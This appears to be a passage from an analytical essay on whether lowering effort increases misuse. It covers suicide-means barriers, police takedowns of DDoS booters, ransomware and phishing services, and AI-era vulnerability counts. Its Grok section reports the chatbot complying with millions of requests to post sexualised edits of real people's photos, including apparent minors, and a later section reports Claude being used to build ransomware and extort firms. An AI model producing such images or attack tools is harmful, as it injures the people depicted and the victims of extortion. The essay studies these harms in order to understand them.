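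The most serious difficulty is probably that nobody can interview those who died. In the Innsbruck study, patients who had taken longer than ten minutes scored considerably higher on a scale of suicidal intent. In the Japanese study, patients whose suicidal thoughts had begun more than a week earlier made up 19 percent of attempts but 39 percent of deaths. Otsuka and colleagues also left out 544 patients because they could not establish when the thoughts had begun. Fifty-two of those patients died, compared with 36 in the group they analysed, so the timing is unknown for most of the deaths in that hospital's records.

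Short delays may prevent a larger share of attempts than of deaths, because impulsive attempts seem to be fatal less often. The difference should be smaller where very lethal means are at hand, as with the Israeli army weapons, since even a brief impulse can then end in death.

### Whether stronger barriers explain the difference

The two kinds of study appear to conflict most sharply in Sri Lanka. Suicides there fell steeply as the government banned pesticides, but locking pesticides up made no measurable difference. One obvious explanation is that a ban is the stronger barrier, because it takes the product off the market, while someone in the house still has the key to a locked container.

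Much of the conflict, though, comes from comparing deaths with attempts. The studies of bans counted deaths, which a ban can reduce without preventing any attempts. The storage trial counted self-poisonings, only 7 percent of which were fatal, and its boxes could help only by preventing attempts or leading people to use a less harmful method. Like the overdose figures after Britain's paracetamol law, the trial gives little reason to think that a little extra effort lastingly reduces the number of people who attempt suicide.

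Strength better explains why the results for the boxes and bridge barriers differed, since a locked box stops only people who can't find the key. But strength can't be the whole explanation, because the warning screens were far weaker than any lock and still turned many people back. Those people were following an advertisement they had just happened to see, so most of them were probably willing to make almost no effort. Unlike the boxes, the warnings also frightened people.

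This explanation is plausible but a little too convenient, because anyone can call a barrier weak after a trial finds no effect and strong after deaths fall. To test it fairly, researchers would need to estimate beforehand how many minutes each barrier adds for the people it is supposed to stop, including those who know where the key is. They could then randomise villages to home boxes, supervised stores or neither, without the school lessons and health-worker training that accompanied the stores in Gujarat, and count attempts and deaths separately.

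## Cybercrime before and after tools were sold, published or seized

The threshold model predicts that misuse jumps when a shared tool appears and falls when it disappears. Booters are a good test of this prediction because sensors count attacks worldwide every week and police have repeatedly taken the sellers offline. The sensors record the attacks customers launch whether or not the target goes down, so they measure attempts, which most of the evidence on suicide barriers did not.

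### What a booter's customers buy

A booter is a website that sells DDoS attacks by subscription. Kopp, Santanna and colleagues (2019), in *DDoS Hide & Seek*, bought plans from four booters and directed the attacks at their own equipment. Basic plans cost between $8 and $20 a month. The attacks averaged 1.4 gigabits of traffic per second, more than most home connections could handle and far more than customers could have produced themselves. A premium plan costing about $179 delivered only a quarter of the advertised traffic.

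A single attack costs very little. Customers of vDOS, once one of the larger booters, paid an average of about 65 cents per attack. A leaked database shows that vDOS earned over $597,000 in two years and launched 915,000 attacks, according to Brunt, Pandey and McCoy in *Booted*.

Most customers use booters to knock opponents out of online games, and some teenagers have used them to disrupt school exams. *Influence, infrastructure, and recentering cybercrime policing* (Collier, Thomas and colleagues, 2021) reports interviews with nine booter operators, who described a very high turnover of young customers. Most bought a few attacks and then stopped. Customers also took few precautions. When police later redirected seized booter sites to a warning page, only about 2 percent of visits came through a public proxy, which hides the visitor's address. According to the model, these customers should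 be the most sensitive to a little extra trouble.

Booters spread gradually, so there is no launch date at which to look for a jump in attacks. Most of the evidence comes from what happened to attacks after booters were shut down.

### Making customers pay another way

From 2014, PayPal closed accounts that researchers had linked to booters. The sites still worked, and almost nothing changed except that many customers now had to pay in Bitcoin, which most people at the time would have had to learn how to buy. Of 23 booters that researchers were monitoring, seven shut down within weeks.

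At vDOS, only 11 percent of the customers who had paid through PayPal switched to Bitcoin. Researchers who analysed the leaked database linked the change in payment to a 40 percent fall in attacks, according to the news site Krebs on Security (2017). The service launched just under 100,000 attacks in its busiest recorded month and just under 60,000 in the last month with data.

These customers had already shown that they were willing to pay for attacks, so the low rate of switching to Bitcoin suggests that effort matters. But the 11 percent should be compared with the share who would have renewed through PayPal, which may also have been low if most customers bought a few attacks and left. Some of those who didn't switch may also have gone to a booter that still took PayPal. Turnover explains the fall in attacks less well, because new customers would normally have replaced the old ones, but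 that fall was measured at only one booter and doesn't show what happened to the total number of attacks.

### The forum closure and the Christmas seizures of 2018

In *Booting the Booters* (2019), Collier, Thomas and colleagues tracked total attacks using decoy servers that resemble the badly configured machines booters exploit and record each attempt to use them in an attack. After adjusting for the season and the rising trend, they found five periods between June 2016 and April 2019 when attacks were well below the expected level. Each followed a widely reported event or a change that was obvious to booter users.

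| Event | Did customers have to find a new supplier? | Change in attacks | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| HackForums, a large hacking forum, closes its booter section (October 2016) | Not necessarily, but booters became harder to find | −30% | 13 weeks |
| A UK court sentences a man over vDOS (December 2017) | No | −24% | 3 weeks |
| Police seize Webstresser, then the largest booter (April 2018) | Yes | −21% | 3 weeks |
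| A US court sentences an author of the Mirai attack software (October 2018) | No | −40% | 8 weeks |
| The FBI seizes 15 booter domains and announces three arrests (December 2018) | Yes | −32% | 10 weeks |

The forum closure is the most useful of these cases for studying effort, because customers lost the place where they found and compared booters but saw no police notice. Users didn't know that the FBI had telephoned the forum's owner. Attacks on UK targets fell by 48 percent and stayed down for 15 weeks. However, police in 13 countries arrested 34 booter users in early December, in the middle of this period, and the vDOS operators had been arrested in September. Some of the fall could therefore be due to fear of arrest or the loss of vDOS.

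The two court cases are hard to reconcile with any explanation based on effort. The largest fall in the table followed one of them, but a sentence doesn't make a booter harder to use. In their 2021 study, Collier and colleagues give good reasons for not believing that sentencing has a consistent effect. Two of the four sentencing events they examined had no visible effect, and booter users never mentioned the cases in the chat channels they read. The falls were also concentrated in countries where sentencing would not be expected to have an effect. The researchers suspect that some large booters had shut down temporarily for unrelated reasons.

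That explanation is plausible, but the researchers first looked for unusual dips and then matched them to events, rather than predicting the pattern in advance. With dozens of arrests, sentences and seizures to choose from, some dips would have had a matching event by chance. The case that the December 2018 seizures had an effect is stronger, because many booters went offline that week and the attack counts that booters publish on their own websites fell at the same time.

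Kopp and colleagues reached a less encouraging conclusion about the same seizures, using traffic records from two internet providers and a large exchange where networks connect. Traffic from attackers to the machines that booters exploit fell sharply after the seizures, by more than 90 percent in one series. But the traffic that reached victims did not fall significantly, and neither did the number of systems under attack.

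The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Collier and colleagues point out that Kopp and colleagues compared the 30 or 40 days before the seizures with the same period afterwards, without adjusting for the season. If attacks normally rise over the Christmas holidays, an unchanged total would hide a real reduction. The studies also counted different attacks. Most of the fall in the decoy data was in LDAP attacks, whereas Kopp and colleagues' count of systems under attack covered only NTP attacks above one gigabit per second, which would have excluded many attacks on home users.

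The seizures probably reduced the number of attacks people launched for about two months. But the study that most directly measured the attacks reaching victims found no improvement, and it is doubtful that the seizures did much for the victims of large attacks.

### The seizures of 2022 and 2023

Police tried again on a larger scale four years later. On 14 December 2022 they seized 49 domains belonging to 48 booters, about half of those then operating, and on 5 May 2023 they seized 13 more domains. Vu, Kristoff and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Aftermath*, had unusually good data on what followed. They hosted the warning page that replaced the seized sites, which gave them 20.7 million records of visits. They combined these with commercial estimates of web traffic, messages from forums and chat channels, and four separate counts of attacks, of which two came from decoy servers, one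 from the security company Netscout and one from the websites of 207 booters.

Of the 48 booters seized in the first wave, 25 came back, half of them within 19 hours. All 11 booters seized in the second wave returned, after a median of 42 hours. Most used nearly the same name, but the sites that returned after the first wave got 80 to 90 percent fewer visits than the originals. Customers only had to notice that the site had moved, find the new address and open another account, and the operator often added free days to make up for the interruption.

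According to the researchers' summary, attacks fell by 20 to 40 percent after the first wave and recovered within about six weeks. The second wave had no clear effect. The percentages in the table below are converted from the coefficients in their statistical models, which adjust for trend and season. The last column gives the change around the previous Christmas, when there were no comparable seizures.

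| Count of attacks | After the first wave, December 2022 | Christmas 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Hopscotch decoy servers | −39% | −37% |
| AmpPot decoy servers | −43% | +24% (could be chance) |
| Netscout, UDP attacks only | −16% | −18% |
| Booters' own figures | −13% | −9% (could be chance) |

The evidence that the seizures caused the drop in attacks is mixed. UDP attacks are the kind most closely associated with booters, and Netscout's count of other attacks did not fall significantly after the first wave, which suggests that the seizures were responsible rather than a general lull. But the Christmas column shows that in two of the four counts, attacks had dropped by about as much a year earlier without police action.

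Vu and colleagues acknowledge this problem and describe the measured reduction as an upper bound. They still think the seizures contributed, because all four counts fell significantly in 2022 but only two did in 2021. That seems reasonable, but the size of the contribution is very uncertain. The Hopscotch estimate, for example, is compatible with a fall of anywhere from 3 to 62 percent.

Christmas seems to have raised attacks in some years and lowered them in others, but Collier and colleagues' objection to the Kopp study assumed a seasonal rise. If December 2018 would have been quiet anyway, adjusting for the season would make the seizures look less effective.

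The clearest result is that visits to the returned sites remained far below their old level while the number of attacks recovered completely. Customers had apparently gone elsewhere, or new customers had replaced them, so the fall in visits alone would overstate the seizures' success. In the terms used for suicide barriers, the seizures worked at the protected site but displaced much of the harm to other sites. About a quarter of the visitors to the warning page had tried more than one seized booter, so many already knew of alternatives.

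### Warnings in search results

From late December 2017 to June 2018, the UK's National Crime Agency (NCA) paid for Google adverts warning people in Britain who searched for booters that denial-of-service attacks were illegal. The adverts were aimed at users aged 16 to 24 and cost a few thousand pounds in all.

Collier and colleagues compared attacks on targets in the UK and the United States, using an index that set both countries at 100 in June 2016. The slope of the British trend fell from 3.2 during 2017 to −0.1 while the adverts ran, and the American slope rose from 5.3 to 6.8. Attacks on UK targets stayed level until August, about two months after the campaign ended, then jumped and began to grow again.

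An advert above the search results adds no effort, because anyone can scroll past it. If the adverts caused the change, they did so by frightening people or by correcting a mistaken belief. Collier and colleagues think correcting the belief is the better explanation. Many young customers thought booters were legal, or at least that nobody minded, and they saw the warning before they had bought anything. Existing customers would have no reason to search, so they wouldn't see it, which might explain why attacks stopped growing but did not fall.

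During this period, the NCA also visited young people at home and invited them to workshops. Moneva and Leukfeldt (2023), in *The effect of online ad campaigns on DDoS-attacks*, suggest that those visits may have caused some or all of the effect. They also evaluated seven later campaigns in six European countries, comparing each country with others that had no adverts. Five campaigns showed no significant change. Attacks fell by 36 percent during the Portuguese campaign and rose by 30 percent during one of the two Dutch campaigns they assessed before the international one.

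Neither result deserves much weight. The Portuguese fall becomes a rise if the comparison is with the week before the campaign, and it is hard to see why a police warning would have increased attacks in the Netherlands. The later campaigns also differed from the British one in that some of their adverts appealed to fairness towards other gamers instead of the law. An earlier study by Moneva, Leukfeldt and Klijnsoon found that these social messages attracted more clicks, but clicks are not evidence that anyone gave up an attack.

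The measurements were also limited because the researchers could see the victim's country but not the attacker's. In records from one booter, only 48 percent of attacks on Dutch targets came from the Netherlands. At that share, an advert that stopped a fifth of Dutch attackers would reduce attacks on Dutch targets by only about a tenth, which this design could easily miss. The later studies therefore don't refute the British result, but it remains a single striking case.

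### Whether effort or fear did the work

The interventions can be roughly ordered by their mix of added effort and warning. The loss of PayPal did little except add effort, and the closure of the forum section had the same effect for customers. The search adverts only gave a warning. A seizure does both, because a customer loses the supplier and finds a police notice in its place.

Attacks fell, or stopped growing, after at least one intervention of each kind, so the record doesn't support a single cause. In Vu and colleagues' forum data, people on HackForums talked more about the risk of arrest by 2023 than five years earlier, and fewer described booters as legal, yet attacks had recovered. Either the fear wasn't strong enough to deter customers or, as the researchers suspect, most customers no longer came from that forum.

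Police also tried to make booters harder to trust. Before the first wave of seizures, the NCA set up fake booters that let people register and then showed them a warning. These received 7,001 visits in about two months, but interest faded within a week or so. Once customers know that some booters are fake, they have to spend time working out which are real, so the tactic adds effort as well as fear. The effect of the fake sites alone is unknown because they ran alongside the seizures.

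A fair test would have search companies randomly assign regions to see either a police warning or a neutral notice, much like the test suggested for warning screens. The payment evidence is the best available on effort alone, and it suggests a considerable effect on one seller's customers.

### When someone publishes the code

Booters save work for their customers, while publishing attack software mainly saves work for potential suppliers. The best-known example is Mirai, a botnet (a network of hijacked devices) built largely from cameras and home routers. In September 2016 it produced what was then reported as the largest denial-of-service attack on record, against Krebs's website. Its author released the source code on HackForums on 30 September, apparently fearing arrest and wanting an innocent reason for having a copy. Three weeks later, another Mirai attack hit the internet company Dyn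 and caused outages at Twitter, Netflix and PayPal.

Mirai had already set a record before anyone else had the code, so the second attack was not necessarily a result of the release. Manos Antonakakis and colleagues reported in 2017 that the botnet had about 200,000 to 300,000 infected devices for much of autumn 2016 and peaked at about 600,000 in late November. By then, many new operators were using modified versions and competing for the same devices. The peak came after one version gained a new way of spreading, so the release may have contributed by letting other people improve the software.

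The researchers recorded more than 15,000 attack commands over five months, but they had almost no baseline because they began monitoring only days before the release. The decoy servers can't provide one because they don't detect the direct attacks that Mirai made. The attacks they did detect fell by 30 percent from late October, when HackForums closed its booter section, so someone who relied on that count alone could conclude that publishing the code had made attacks rarer. The better-supported conclusion is that publication increased the number of people running such botnets, while its effect on the total number of attacks is unknown.

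### Phishing kits and rented ransomware

Phishing kits are ready-made copies of bank and company login pages that criminals use to steal passwords. According to Europol, the European Union's police agency, LabHost rented out kits for an average of $249 a month and had about 10,000 users and at least 40,000 fraudulent domains when police shut it down in April 2024. Those figures show that many people will pay to avoid building a fake site, but they don't measure how much phishing the same people would have done without LabHost, because kits were already common and some customers must have moved from another supplier. Vu and colleagues count removing phishing sites among the measures that help for a time without solving the problem.

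Ransomware has a similar market. In "ransomware as a service", developers supply the software and "affiliates" carry out the attacks for a share of the ransom. Police from several countries disrupted LockBit, the largest such service, in February 2024, but it was back online within a week.

By that measure the operation failed, but the NCA reported in May 2024 that the average monthly number of LockBit attacks in the UK had fallen by 73 percent and the number of active affiliates had dropped from 194 to 69. LockBit's reputation had suffered badly because police had taken over its website and published information about its members. Affiliates may have left because they feared arrest, rather than because the work had become less convenient.

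The fall in LockBit attacks did not mean an equal fall in ransomware. Affiliates could take their skills to rival services, several of which grew quickly that year. The analysis company Chainalysis estimated that ransom payments worldwide fell by 35 percent in 2024, from $1.25 billion to about $814 million, although ransomware groups listed more victims on their websites than in any earlier year. More victims were apparently refusing to pay. Listings are a poor count of attacks, since criminals can invent or repeat them, but they provide no evidence that the disruption made attacks less common overall.

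An affiliate also has more reason to persist than a booter customer does, because one successful attack can bring in a large sum. Renting the software removes only part of the work, since the affiliate must still break into a company and negotiate with it. The NCA found that, even with the software, as many as 114 of the 194 LockBit affiliates had apparently never received a ransom.

### Published flaws that nobody uses

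When researchers discover a flaw in a program, they sometimes publish exploit code, which demonstrates how to take advantage of it. Others can then skip a highly skilled step, so if effort is a barrier to misuse, attacks should rise sharply.

In 2012, Leyla Bilge and Tudor Dumitraş used records from 11 million computers to study 18 flaws that attackers had exploited before the public knew about them. The attacks went on for an average of 312 days before the flaws became public. Afterwards, the number of attacks grew by a factor of between 2 and 100,000.

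Lower effort is only one explanation for the rise in attacks after disclosure. Attackers have reason to use a flaw sparingly while it is secret, because that is when it is most valuable to them. After disclosure that reason is gone, and a patch will soon close the opening, so the same attackers have reason to hurry. Criminals also learn from the disclosure that the flaw exists, with or without working code. And somebody had already thought each of the 18 flaws worth exploiting, so they can't show what happens after a typical disclosure.

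Jay Jacobs and colleagues examined about 76,000 software flaws published between 2009 and 2018 and found evidence that attackers had used only 5.5 percent of them. About half of the exploited flaws had no public exploit code. Attackers had evidently written their own code when a flaw was worth the effort, and had ignored thousands of other flaws.

The true share must be somewhat higher, because security companies can only report the attacks they detect. Even so, these figures are hard to reconcile with the idea that the difficulty of writing an exploit is usually what stops attackers. Florêncio and Herley's economic argument explains them better, since a flaw is useless to a thief unless enough people run the software and there is some way to make money from it. Published code probably matters a great deal for the few flaws that meet both conditions. To measure its effect, researchers would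 need to compare similar flaws with and without published code, and even that comparison could be biased because people tend to write code for the flaws they expect to matter.

### Customers leave and operators rebuild

Customers and operators in the booter market responded very differently to similar obstacles. Many customers stopped visiting a site that had changed its address, and most vDOS customers did not take up Bitcoin. Operators treated such obstacles as a routine part of the business, and some kept spare domains ready. After the first wave of seizures, they took a median of 8 hours to get from registering a new domain to having a working site. After the second wave, the median was 2 hours, and for the nine booters that police had seized twice, it was 1 hour.

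An operator has good reason to restore a seized booter, because an hour's work brings the service back for thousands of people. Police have to gather evidence and obtain court orders before each seizure, so a seizure can take them longer than it takes the operator to recover.

Of the 48 booters seized in the first wave, 23 never returned, and one operator offered the site's source code for sale. Collier and colleagues found that server managers, who do the tedious technical work on which many booters depend, were the most vulnerable people. One had quit after the 2018 seizures because the work no longer seemed worth the risk. Few others had the skills to take over, and one operator complained in a chat channel that a once-good service had crumbled after its manager left.

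Many small booters own no attack equipment and resell the capacity of larger ones, which creates a bottleneck of the kind described earlier. One operator said that 70 percent of the service's power came from other sites. Ten suppliers accounted for 97 percent of this wholesale business in the requests that Vu and colleagues recorded after the seizures. Removing a major supplier should therefore disrupt many booters at once, as seems to have happened when Webstresser closed. But the two largest booters, which accounted for more than half of self-reported attacks, survived both waves of seizures in 2022 and 2023.

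The market recovered in a different form each time. After the 2018 seizures, one surviving booter grew to about 60 percent of the market. After the 2022 seizures, the recovery came from many small new services, according to *Taking Down Booters*, a summary by the Cambridge researchers on their group's blog, Light Blue Touchpaper. Setting up a booter takes little skill because ready-made website code is easy to find. The forum section that closed in 2016 had been customers' most convenient meeting place. It was never successfully replaced, and sellers moved to scattered chat channels on Discord and Telegram. Attacks still grew steadily for almost two years from early 2017.

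## AI misuse observed when a tool became easier to use

Booters let people order denial-of-service attacks with a few clicks. In the last days of 2025, it became about as easy to make sexualised edits of other people's photographs on the social network X. Anyone who saw a picture there could reply to it and ask Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, to change it, and Grok then posted the altered picture in public. People had been able to make such images for years, so the episode is a natural experiment, which researchers can study like a trial although nobody arranged it as one.

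*@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou, 2026) describes the older process as four steps: finding a capable tool, obtaining and uploading a photograph of the target, generating the image in private, and publishing it somewhere else. Grok merged these into one request. The old steps were not very difficult, but a mildly interested person might give up at any of them.

X launched the editing feature on 29 December 2025. *Grok generated around three million sexualised images this month, according to research* (Gilmour, 2026) reports that X limited image generation to paying users on 9 January 2026 (late on the 8th in some American accounts). On 14 January, X announced that Grok would no longer edit pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing, even for paying users.

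### Two estimates of the number of images

The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, produced the higher estimate. It used AI to help classify a random sample of 20,000 images that Grok had posted between 29 December and 8 January. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports that 12,995 of them, or 65 percent, were classified as sexualised. Applied to all 4.6 million images from those 11 days, that share gives about 3.0 million. The sample included 101 sexualised images of people who appeared to be children, which scales up to about 23,000.

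The New York Times estimated a lower figure of at least 1.8 million. In *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) used data from the analytics company Tweet Binder, which counted more than 4.4 million Grok images between 31 December and 8 January. They ran 525,000 of these through two AI models, one to identify images of women and the other to judge whether an image was sexual, then checked a selection by hand. At least 41 percent were probably sexualised images of women.

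The CCDH and the Times counted different things. The CCDH included men and children and treated any picture of someone in underwear or swimwear as sexualised, while the Times counted only women and meant its estimate to be conservative. Sampling error can't explain the gap between their estimates, because with a sample of 20,000 images it is only about 30,000 either way on the CCDH's total.

Neither total is a count of abuse. The news agency AFP noted in a report on SpaceDaily that the CCDH did not say how many of the images were made without the consent of the person pictured. Some were jokes, including a picture of Musk in a bikini that he posted himself on 31 December. But a large share were probably abusive. *Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026) examined 50,000 posts mentioning Grok from the week of the launch, nearly all of them replies. In 97.5 percent of the replies, the person calling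 on Grok had not written the original post.

A third count is harder to reconcile with the others. The researcher Genevieve Oh followed Grok's account for 24 hours on 5 and 6 January and found about 6,700 sexualised images an hour, which Fortune (2026) reports was 85 percent of the account's output. That implies about 7,900 images an hour overall, but the Times's total averages more than 20,000 an hour. Oh may have missed many images or chosen a quiet day.

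Oh also found an average of 79 such images an hour on the five other leading websites. TechSpot treats 79 as their combined output, but The Star's *Musk’s Grok AI generated thousands of undressed images per hour on X* (2026) describes it as an average, presumably for each site. Grok therefore produced 85 times as many as the other five together if 79 is the combined figure, or 17 times as many if it is the figure per site. Both ratios probably exaggerate Grok's share of all such images, because many users of dedicated undressing apps never publish the results.

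### Before the launch and after each restriction

| Period | What Grok allowed on X | What researchers counted |
|---|---|---|
| 22–30 December | Image generation, with the new editing feature from the 29th | 311,762 images of every kind |
| 31 December–8 January | Free editing, with daily limits | More than 4.4 million images, at least 41% of them sexualised images of women |
| 13–14 January | Paying users only | Under 10% of images showed people in minimal attire |
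| 19 February–27 March | Paying users only, and no revealing edits of real people | About 3% of image conversations contained a sexualised image of a real person made on request |

The number of sexualised images rose sharply. Even if all 311,762 earlier images had been sexualised, the Times's low estimate for the next nine days would be nearly six times that number. The real increase was probably much larger.

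That baseline includes the feature's first two days, which allows a rough estimate of output between the launch and Musk's post. The CCDH's total begins on 29 December and the Times's on 31 December, and they differ by 120,000 to 220,000 images. If those images all date from 29 and 30 December, Grok was producing 13,000 to 27,000 images a day in the week before the launch, 60,000 to 110,000 a day just after it, and about 490,000 a day once Musk had posted. On these figures, the new feature multiplied output by two to eight, and the craze after Musk's post multiplied it by another four to eight.

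This calculation is fragile because it subtracts one large total from another that a different organisation reported, and a 3 percent discrepancy between them could reduce the lower figure to zero. The week before the launch also included Christmas. Still, the calculation suggests that the feature alone accounts for only part of the increase.

Less is known about the number of images after the paywall. Conger and colleagues write that the paywall significantly reduced it, and a news report carried by LexisNexis (2026) describes a "noticeable decline" in explicit deepfakes, but neither gives a figure. 404 Media's *Masterful Gambit* reports that the paywall was also incomplete.

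The research group AI Forensics found that about half of Grok's images between 25 December and 1 January showed people in minimal attire. By 13–14 January the share was below 10 percent, according to the group's *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026).

This fall is difficult to interpret because X didn't announce its ban on revealing edits until 14 January. A price alone would lower the share of sexualised images only if the people who wanted them were less willing to pay than everyone else, which is possible, since many were joining in a joke. But AI Forensics took the fall as a sign that X had installed safeguards, and a filter that was already on before the announcement would explain it more directly, so the fall can't be attributed to the paywall.

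### What remained in February and March

Fontana and colleagues studied what people were still doing with Grok several weeks later. Using ten accounts set up for the purpose, they checked Grok's public replies at random times and collected just over two million conversations. Grok had generated an image in 51,477 of these, and the researchers could still retrieve the images for 50,041. An AI model flagged 2,643 conversations as cases where a user had asked for a sexualised image of a real person and Grok had complied. One researcher reviewed all of these by hand and confirmed 1,526, or 3.05 percent of the conversations with retrievable images. Excluding 57 in which users presented themselves as the person pictured lowers the figure to 2.94 percent.

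This 3 percent can't be compared with the earlier 65 percent to measure the effect of the restrictions, because the definitions are too different. The CCDH counted any picture of someone in swimwear, while Fontana and colleagues required an explicit request to sexualise a real person. They also had no data from before the restrictions, and they say they can't tell whether this kind of misuse had gone up or down.

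Images of all kinds seem to have become a much smaller share of Grok's use. Bouchaud found that at least a quarter of the posts mentioning Grok in late December asked for an image. In the later study, only 2.5 percent of conversations contained an image that Grok had made. Refusals account for some of the difference, because the first figure includes requests that Grok turned down, but they probably don't explain a tenfold gap.

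A small group of people made most of the remaining images. The 1,526 cases came from 839 users. The 170 users who made more than one request accounted for 56 percent of the cases, and the nine most active for 20 percent. The threshold model predicts roughly this pattern after a barrier goes up, since casual users should leave first. But misuse may have been just as concentrated in early January, when nobody measured it the same way.

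### Causes other than effort

Making the images took less effort, but they were also free, public, and suddenly fashionable on a platform that did little to stop them.

TechSpot contrasts Grok, which was free, with the usual undressing apps, which charge their users. Effort includes money, so Grok being free is an alternative only to the narrower explanation that the surge came from saving people time and steps. The paywall might have separated the effects of price and speed, because it restored a price but left the process as quick as before. However, a subscription also gives X a user's payment details, so someone who feared being identified would have had a second reason to stop.

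The craze is a more serious rival explanation. Musk's post and the thousands of images that followed probably enlarged the pool of would-be actors (the threshold model's N) by giving the idea to people who had never considered it. A craze and a low barrier also reinforce each other, because a craze spreads faster when people can join in by typing one sentence. Crazes also fade on their own, so output might have fallen after 8 January without any restriction.

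Grok often posted its edits on X directly beneath the target's own picture, and this public display gave the requester an audience and a way to humiliate the target. If convenience were all that mattered, Grok's own app and website, which offered the same kind of editing in private, should have seen a similar surge. AI Forensics and the magazine Wired found that the app and website produced images far more explicit than those Grok made on X. But outsiders can't count private images, so they can't tell whether a similar surge occurred.

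Bloomberg's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026) reports that the Grok app still let people generate pictures without a subscription after the paywall went up on X. Some of the people who disappeared from the public counts may have switched to the app. If so, the paywall displaced some of the harm instead of preventing it, although an image that nobody else sees does less damage than one posted under the victim's name.

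The effect of weak safeguards is hard to separate from the effect of low effort. Bouchaud concluded from how explicit some successful requests were that Grok was not filtering requests adequately. If an equally convenient tool had refused them, people would have had to go back to the four-step process, so a refusal works largely by restoring the effort that the tool removed.

Activity on a different forum rose when the legal risk increased but the effort did not. On one section of the message board 4chan, people ask strangers to make sexual images of someone they name. Cuevas and Ribeiro (2026), in *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, tracked posts there around the passage of the Take It Down Act, a US law against publishing such images. Posts rose well above a comparison series the researchers had constructed, and 86 percent of those they sampled were requests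 of this kind. The law probably did not cause the rise. MrDeepFakes, one of the largest forums for such material, closed the same year, and some of its users may have moved to 4chan. Still, the result shows that many people were willing to write a post and wait for a stranger's help.

Even so, the older sites never approached Grok's scale. At its peak in 2023, MrDeepFakes hosted 43,000 videos of 3,800 people. Grok produced at least 1.8 million sexualised images in nine days, though still images take less work than videos. Lower effort was very likely necessary for this, because a craze could hardly have spread so quickly through a four-step process. It is unknown how much of the increase came from lower effort alone, and the sixfold minimum is not an estimate of that share.

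### More recorded flaws, and more that attackers use

Breaking into computers takes more skill than generating an image with AI, but AI has made one part of it, finding software flaws, much easier. The security company VulnCheck had counted 100,222 publicly recorded flaws for 2026 by 13 November (Cornelißen, 2026, *100.000 CVEs*). Another tally put the 2025 total at 48,150, so the daily average in 2026 was about 2.4 times the 2025 rate.

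Josh Bressers of VulnCheck attributes most of the surge to people searching code with AI. Many of them are researchers and companies who report what they find so that developers can fix it. The surge is an example of how quickly a useful activity can grow once it takes less work. It has also worn down some of the people who receive the reports. In October, Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used program curl, began handling less serious reports in public so that more people could help.

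VulnCheck says that attackers have exploited about 1.4 percent of the recorded flaws, and that this share has stayed steady. Because the total has doubled, a steady share means twice as many exploited flaws. At 1.4 percent, 48,150 flaws would include about 670 exploited ones, and 100,222 would include about 1,400. VulnCheck's own list for 2026 contained 1,363.

If attackers' working time had limited how many flaws they exploited, doubling the supply of flaws would have left that number unchanged and halved the share exploited to 0.7 percent. Either attackers had spare capacity, or something let them do more work. AI may have done this, but a larger choice of flaws that were easy to exploit would produce the same figures.

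Google's threat researchers count far fewer exploited flaws than VulnCheck but also found an increase. Woollacott (2026), in *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw*, reports that their average count rose about 70 percent, from 10.5 a month in 2025 to 18 a month between January and August 2026. Zero-days, flaws that attackers exploit before the developer can issue a fix, rose only from 8 a month to 11. If the overall counts include zero-days, the number of other exploited flaws rose from 2.5 a month to 7.

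So most of the growth came from attacks on flaws that were already on public record, which left attackers with less work to do. This fits the idea that effort matters, although attacks through secret flaws are also the hardest to detect. In July, *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* (Poireault, 2026) quoted a VulnCheck researcher who thought that AI was so far helping people find flaws more than exploit them.

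AI had also not flooded the internet with working attack code by the summer. VulnCheck's staff had reviewed more than 17,800 pieces of exploit code posted online by mid-August, compared with just over 20,000 in all of 2025. Peterson (2026), in *Death By 20,000 PoCs*, notes that AI-written fakes had become common for well-known flaws. Staff most often rejected a posting because it contained no exploit code.

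### Delays and gaps in the count

The steady 1.4 percent may not last, because attackers take time to use a flaw. The median delay between publication and exploitation was 120 days in 2025 and 80 days in the first half of 2026. If half of the remaining exploitation happens every 80 days, and flaws were published at an even rate through the year, about a third of the exploitation of 2026's flaws would not yet have happened by mid-November. Publication was speeding up, so the remaining share would be larger. But lists of exploited flaws usually go by the date of listing, so a list for 2026 can include flaws from earlier years.

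A surge in new flaws could explain some or all of the fall from 120 days to 80. It lowers the average age of the flaws available to attack, so the typical age at exploitation drops even if attackers work no faster.

Zero Day Clock, a public scoreboard of exploited flaws, reports the number of flaws recorded and the number exploited separately instead of as a ratio. More organisations can now file records of flaws, so the number recorded rises even if attackers' behaviour doesn't change. If many of the added records describe trivial flaws that nobody would have filed before, a steady exploited share means that attackers are using a larger fraction of the serious flaws.

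Detection also depends on where people look. In November 2026 VulnCheck published a batch of flaws in OpenEMR, a medical records program, and set up decoy copies of the software in seven countries. *OpenEMR Electronic Health Record Platform Under Siege* (Baines, 2026) reports that attacks began within a day. Over 23 days the decoys recorded more than 1,000 attacks on eight different flaws, none of which appeared in the US government's catalogue of exploited flaws. Without the decoys, those eight might have been counted as unused. The attacks came from only 12 internet addresses, so an increase of eight in the number of flaws known to be exploited may reflect the work of very few people.

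The number of exploited flaws has therefore risen, probably by between 70 percent and a little over double. None of these counts measures how many more attacks or victims there were.

### Offenders whom AI developers catch

AI developers can see some misuse directly because they can examine what people ask their models to do. Anthropic's threat intelligence report of August 2025 describes a seller in Britain who used Anthropic's model Claude to build ransomware and offered it to other criminals for $400 to $1,200. Anthropic judged that this person could not have made the essential parts work without the model. The report also describes a criminal who used Claude to steal data from at least 17 organisations and extort them, a campaign that would once have needed a team.

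Google and OpenAI gave more restrained accounts in 2025. In January, Google's threat researchers wrote that less skilled offenders used its model Gemini to learn and build tools faster, but that they had seen no new kinds of attack. In October, OpenAI reported that offenders were mostly adding AI to their existing methods to work faster. Models have improved a great deal since, so these limits may no longer hold.

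By the threshold model, faster work should also draw in people who would otherwise have given up, so "faster, but nothing new" is less reassuring than readers often assume. The companies' case histories can't show how often that happens, because even the ransomware seller might have found a human partner, or bought a kit to resell, if Claude had refused. Trials that give novices the same task with and without AI are better suited to measuring how much it adds.

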